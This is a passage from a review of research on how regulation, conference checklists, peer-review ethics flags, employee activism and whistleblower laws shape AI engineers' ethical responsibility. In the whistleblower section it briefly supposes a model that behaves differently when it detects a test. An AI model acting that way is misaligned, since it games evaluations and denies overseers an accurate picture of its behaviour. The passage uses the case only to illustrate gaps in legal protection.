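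The group first discussed how the tool learned what was false. The data scientists had used the verdicts of fact-checking organisations as the correct answers, though they knew that fact-checkers sometimes disagree. They had also assumed, for example, that misinformation spreads faster than accurate news. The group worked out that if the tool flagged a true statement, a platform might censor it unfairly, and if it missed a false one, people who trusted the tool might let the falsehood spread.

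The data scientists accepted these criticisms but considered the problems outside their project's remit. They hoped that larger and better-balanced data would reduce the tool's limitations. The social scientists replied that more data would not settle who decides what is true. Eventually one of the data scientists said, "We have opened a can of worms, what do we do about this?"

The group agreed that developers who publish such models should also publish a report on their assumptions and the models' limits. The project released the code it used to collect its data so that others could check every choice. This was a step towards openness, though machine learning researchers often release code anyway.

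The project's first technical papers left out what the group had learned, because the data scientists had to publish on a schedule agreed before the collaboration began and most of the joint conclusions came too late. The research centre that housed the project was publicly committed to responsible innovation, but the project's own plan had not included it. Eight months of conversation helped the data scientists see more of the consequences of their work but did not change their deliverables or deadlines.

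## Laws, company rules and collective action

Laws, conference rules and staff protests can change what engineers have to deliver, which conversation alone failed to do in the misinformation project. It is harder to tell whether they also change what engineers think their job includes, because people can obey a rule without caring about the reason for it.

### What data protection law taught engineers

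Engineers in Europe seem to know more about responsible AI than engineers elsewhere, and many credit the law. Deng and colleagues found this in studies from seven countries, including Germany, Italy and Finland. Practitioners in these European countries often said they knew about privacy and security because of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Practitioners in the United States and United Kingdom more often first learned about the subject through company policies or public debate. Australians mentioned their government's voluntary AI Ethics Principles, so rules can apparently raise awareness without penalties.

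Engineers learned mostly about privacy from the law. In studies published before 2023, privacy was the main concern developers raised, usually about software in general rather than AI. Privacy also came first in all four surveys in the review that compared how practitioners rank different concerns. Fairness and transparency ranked fairly high in two of them and lower in the other two. An engineer who learned about ethics from the GDPR would probably ask whether a hospital may store patients' messages, but perhaps not whether its translation software works as well in Somali as in Spanish.

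This evidence comes mainly from people's own accounts of how they became aware. News coverage and company training may have influenced them as much as the law itself, and these accounts are not enough to separate their effects.

Law also helps employees who already care about ethics, many of whom told researchers that they cite the risk of breaking a law to get time and money for their work. Someone who wants three weeks to test a loan model for discrimination can present the test as a condition of doing business. Deng and colleagues report that this works best in companies with established legal and compliance departments. Laws that had not yet taken effect, such as the EU's AI Act, helped too, because companies wrote policies and created jobs in anticipation. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed expected regulation to strengthen their position, and these studies suggest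 that it did.

### A vote on clients at a German start-up

Sloane and Zakrzewski (2022) carried out 64 interviews for *German AI Start-Ups and “AI Ethics”*. Nearly two-thirds of the interviewees were founders or co-founders, and 30 per cent were employees. The others worked for start-up associations or accelerators.

One company used computer vision to improve production in mechanical manufacturing. Its employees wanted a say in which clients it took on, and especially the ability to refuse military work. Management set up an "ethics council" of an employee, a doctoral candidate and a student, who surveyed the staff about what mattered to them. Employees then scored each proposed client or project in a spreadsheet. The company went ahead if the average score was below a set threshold and discussed cases just above it with the council. Senior managers rejected extreme cases outright.

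Under this arrangement, the company asks engineers to judge what a system is for, which most engineers in earlier studies left to clients or managers. But the founders still effectively made each decision, and they had a business reason to consult staff. One said the company depended on young people who would accept low salaries, so it offered them an appealing workplace with free beer, cereal and "real participation". A founder who could hire more easily might feel less need to consult staff.

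Sloane and Zakrzewski trace the arrangement to *Mitbestimmung*, or co-determination, the German tradition of giving employees a part in running companies. Germany passed its first law on works councils, which represent a company's employees, in 1920, and a 1976 law gives employees seats on the supervisory boards of large companies. Staff at AI start-ups tend not to belong to unions, but Sloane and Zakrzewski argue that these employees still expect to be consulted and now call this ethics. If so, a law can influence what people think they are entitled to judge even in companies where it has little direct effect.

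A shortage of skilled staff explains the spreadsheet about equally well. The interviews can't show which explanation is right, since most were with founders, who may describe participation more generously than their employees would. The pandemic prevented the researchers from observing the companies as planned. They also asked participants to picture the company and stick imaginary notes marked "ethics" wherever ethics played a role. Participants had unlimited notes, which may have encouraged them to find ethics everywhere.

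### Comparing China and the United States

Di Di compared American and Chinese technology workers in a 2023 study. The Americans worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality. The Chinese workers were more optimistic and saw big data and AI as a way to reduce income gaps between regions. Deng and colleagues, who summarise the study in their review, interpret this as a sign of low awareness of responsible AI in China. They add that people there more readily accept government use of facial recognition.

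But income gaps between regions are also a question of fairness. The Chinese workers may have been no less aware of ethics, but concerned about a different inequality and more hopeful about it. Researchers who look for the concerns that American companies list under "responsible AI" will tend to find more of them in America.

Politics may also affect the answers, since criticising surveillance to a researcher is riskier in China than in California. China has also had a comprehensive data protection law since November 2021, so the difference between countries is not simply whether they have such a law.

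Di and Nishikawa (2025) later interviewed 98 technology workers in China and the United States for *Navigating ethical boundaries*, asking how they dealt with conflicts between their own principles and their companies' practices. In both countries, some workers commonly went along with what the market demanded, some compromised their personal ethics, and some upheld ethical guidelines while criticising them. Workers in the two countries put these responses into practice differently. Those who compromised their principles must have recognised a conflict first, so lack of awareness was not the difficulty for many of these workers.

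### When a conference asked for broader impacts

University researchers often work at the start of the supply chain, where it is easiest to say that a method's uses are unknown. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, tried to make them think about those uses by requiring every paper to include a broader impact statement on its possible consequences for society, good and bad.

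*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analyses the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. It counts about 10 per cent as opting out, for example by writing "not applicable". The rate was 25 per cent for theory papers and 2 per cent for papers on applications. Three-quarters of the theory papers included a statement, even though the conference had told researchers doing very theoretical work that they could opt out.

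Most statements were short, and the average length was 169 words. In a separate survey of authors, the vast majority had spent less than two hours on theirs, and just under half less than one. Statements used more positive than negative words, though Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure. The longest statement by far, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of that paper's authors had contributed mainly by analysing these questions, so even the most thorough statement relied considerably on specialists.

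*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examined a sample of 300 statements. Bias came up in 24 per cent, privacy in 19 per cent and effects on labour in only 6 per cent, which suggests what researchers recognised as a social effect. An author who had read about biased algorithms could write about bias in an hour, but would need longer to work out whose job a new method might affect.

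NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after a year. The 2021 organisers said that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom in how they discussed their work's impact, and they introduced a checklist that included a question on whether the paper discussed possible negative effects on society. The discussion now counted towards the page limit, although the organisers allowed an extra page for the new requirements. The NeurIPS checklist attached to *ARA* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to check whether research is reproducible, still includes a question on whether the paper discusses both positive and negative impacts.

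The trial lasted only a year, authors had few examples to follow, and nothing in the process rewarded a good statement. Even researchers who care about the effects of their work may give those effects less space in order to satisfy collaborators, funders and reviewers, according to research cited in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024).

### Checklists and ethics flags

EMNLP, a conference on language technology, published the checklists for all its accepted papers in 2025. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed the answers for 3,214 papers and report that 53 per cent of authors dismissed the potential risks or social impacts of their work. When authors in the main track answered "no" to a question, 44.9 per cent of the explanations were empty, very brief or otherwise poor. Six per cent of all checklists contained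 contradictory answers.

Some authors who denied any risk may have been right, since a new way of measuring grammatical errors is unlikely to hurt anyone. But people who had thought carefully about the questions would not often contradict themselves. The 53 per cent is also far above the 10 per cent who opted out at NeurIPS in 2020. The two conferences cover different subjects and asked different questions, so the gap proves little, though ticking "no" is easier than writing that one's work has no impact.

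Some conferences also let reviewers flag a paper for ethical concerns. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, looked at what authors did next. They collected 47,893 submissions to the ICLR conference and found 2,498 that a reviewer had flagged. Of these, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn, and the researchers traced 446 to a later public version. They then compared the part of each paper that the reviewer had objected to:

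| Change in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a new paragraph on limitations | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The 17 per cent include authors who removed identifying details from data, added safety tests or obtained consent. The study doesn't show whether the flag led to these changes, because a project can change for many reasons between conferences.

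Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left them out of the later version. The researchers invited 25 authors to give interviews, but only three did. One described peer review as "really about an editorial process", and another compared it to a coin flip. These authors treated an ethical objection as a comment on how they had presented the work.

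The finding that 83 per cent left the research itself unchanged is less damning than it first appears. Some flags were probably mistaken, since usually only one of three to five reviewers raised the concern. The sample leaves out authors who changed their methods and got the paper accepted, and any who abandoned a project because of a flag. The researchers also didn't measure how often authors redo experiments after a purely technical objection. If that is equally rare, authors may be resisting extra work of any kind rather than ethics in particular.

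Part of the problem is that reviewers see a paper only after its authors have collected the data and run the experiments. Nishi and colleagues suggest an ethics review before the main submission and want authors to disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit. Disclosure would be easy to introduce and would stop authors from escaping an objection by changing conferences.

### Google staff and Project Maven

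Engineers have occasionally set the rules for their employers. In 2018 Google employees learned that the company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify vehicles and other objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees eventually signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai that began "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." About a dozen resigned. Google replied that its software was for non-offensive uses.

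Bloomberg reported that nine engineers had refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that isolates sensitive data and would have helped Google win military contracts. The work was technically ordinary, but they refused because of who would use the feature, a question that engineers who take a modular view of software leave to others.

In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published principles in which it pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, though it would continue other work with the military. The staff had won most of what they asked for, but other contractors continued the project. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it removed the pledges about weapons and surveillance.

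In a 2020 review of six years of such activism, Haydn Belfield attributed its successes to a shared culture and to the bargaining power of people with scarce skills. This fits the German start-up, where scarce staff also got a say in choosing clients. It also implies that staff can lose this power if their skills become less scarce. A company that made a promise for fear of losing them could then break it, whereas a works council would still have its legal rights.

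Chinese engineers have organised too. In *Tech Workers and Rising Class Consciousness in China*, JS Tan, a software engineer who had organised colleagues at Microsoft over climate and military contracts, discusses Chinese workers' resistance to "996", a schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. In 2019 supporters wrote a software licence that required users to obey labour law. They used the licence to make demands of employers, whereas the deepfake developers in Widder and colleagues' study saw their own licence as a reason they could not restrict anyone. The Chinese campaigners were, however, protecting fellow programmers more than the people their software affected.

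### The 2026 dispute over military use

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow the military to use its model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic already supplied the military but refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that kill without human control. The government then stopped using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a risk to the military supply chain.

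Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, which asked their leaders to insist on the same two restrictions. Within hours of the government's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that it said contained similar limits. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned in March over the agreement. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google also signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor, after it sued the government.

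Google staff in 2018 wanted their company out of warfare altogether, while the people who signed the 2026 letter accepted military customers and asked for limits on two uses. More engineers may now think that helping the military is right, or the signers may have asked for what they thought they could get. Either way, they believed they were partly responsible for how a customer used the model. They also tried to answer an argument common at frontier labs, that refusing is pointless because a competitor will agree. If staff at every company refuse the same work, no competitor can take it over.

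An open letter can't show what employees who didn't sign it thought. Signing is also a smaller sacrifice than giving up a salary, and the companies employ many thousands of people who did neither.

### Protection for people who report a danger

A single engineer with a worry can't count on hundreds of colleagues. Coxon published his concerns on social media when he left Anthropic. Whistleblower laws are meant to give people like him a safer choice, but how much protection they get depends on where they work and what they want to report:

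| Place | Who has protection | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California, frontier AI law in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of that law |
| United States, federal law | Depends on the statute; for example, employees of listed companies | Mostly breaches of particular laws, such as securities fraud |
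| European Union, whistleblower directive | Almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act from August 2026 |

California's law also requires the largest developers to provide an internal channel for reporting concerns anonymously and to keep those who use it informed. That would help people like the nine developers who told Griffin they had nowhere to report them. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. An engineer who finds that a model gives women lower credit limits would have to rely on older laws, such as California's general protection for employees who report illegal conduct.

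The Californian law protects only employees with safety jobs, so it also reproduces the division between safety staff and other engineers that appears throughout this literature. Suppose an engineer who works on making training faster notices that a model behaves differently when it detects a test. A colleague on the safety team could report this under the new protections, but the engineer could not. It would therefore be prudent for the engineer to pass the concern to the colleague, and the engineer would have a good reason to think of safety as somebody else's job.

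The European rules cover far more people, but they generally protect only those who report breaches of law, so a danger that no law forbids may fall outside them. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if no one has broken a law.

There is little evidence so far of how people use these protections. California's attorney general must publish anonymised summaries of the reports received, but only from 2027. One earlier case relied on securities law. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's staff agreements discouraged employees from contacting regulators. Federal law gave them a clearer route for complaining about restrictions on speaking than for complaining about a dangerous model.

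Legal protection also tends to come late. A dismissed engineer can sue and may win years later, which is little help to someone on a work visa. And no law can stop other employers from quietly deciding not to hire the engineer.

### When compliance takes the place of judgement

Some evidence supports the fear that rules turn ethics into paperwork. Deng and colleagues review studies of finance, recruitment and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied. Companies in these fields often made fairness testing a formal requirement, but rarely provided the experts or support to do it well. Deng and colleagues compare this with Lauren Edelman's research on American employers, who responded to discrimination laws by creating personnel procedures. Courts came to accept these procedures as evidence of good faith, even when little else had changed.

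Some of the people Sloane and Zakrzewski interviewed thought of ethics partly as full compliance with regulation, especially data protection law. On this view, an engineer has a clear duty that ends once the work complies. Legality was a reason to stop for Orr and Davis's interviewee from government, who said that a project's ethics were "nice to think about" once it was legal.

But many of these people would not have gone further without the law. Before the GDPR, a developer who kept customers' locations for no reason probably had no broader moral judgement for the regulation to replace. Having to justify storing people's details gives more responsibility, even if narrow, to someone who had never thought about the people in a dataset. The loss is greater for someone like Johan, the city's data scientist, who could see that a project might meet every regulation and still be a bad idea. If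 his managers treated compliance as the end of the discussion, they would lose the benefit of his judgement.

The effect of a rule depends partly on its design. A checklist question that authors can answer with one word requires very little of them, while the German company's spreadsheet made employees give an opinion that could lose the company a client. Deng and colleagues recommend laws that make companies justify their trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they identified. A company making hospital translation software would then have to show a regulator which faults its team had found, which it had fixed, and why it released the software without fixing the rest. A company could still write a plausible justification afterwards, so the regulator would need the project's dated records and enough technical knowledge to question the engineers who made the choices.
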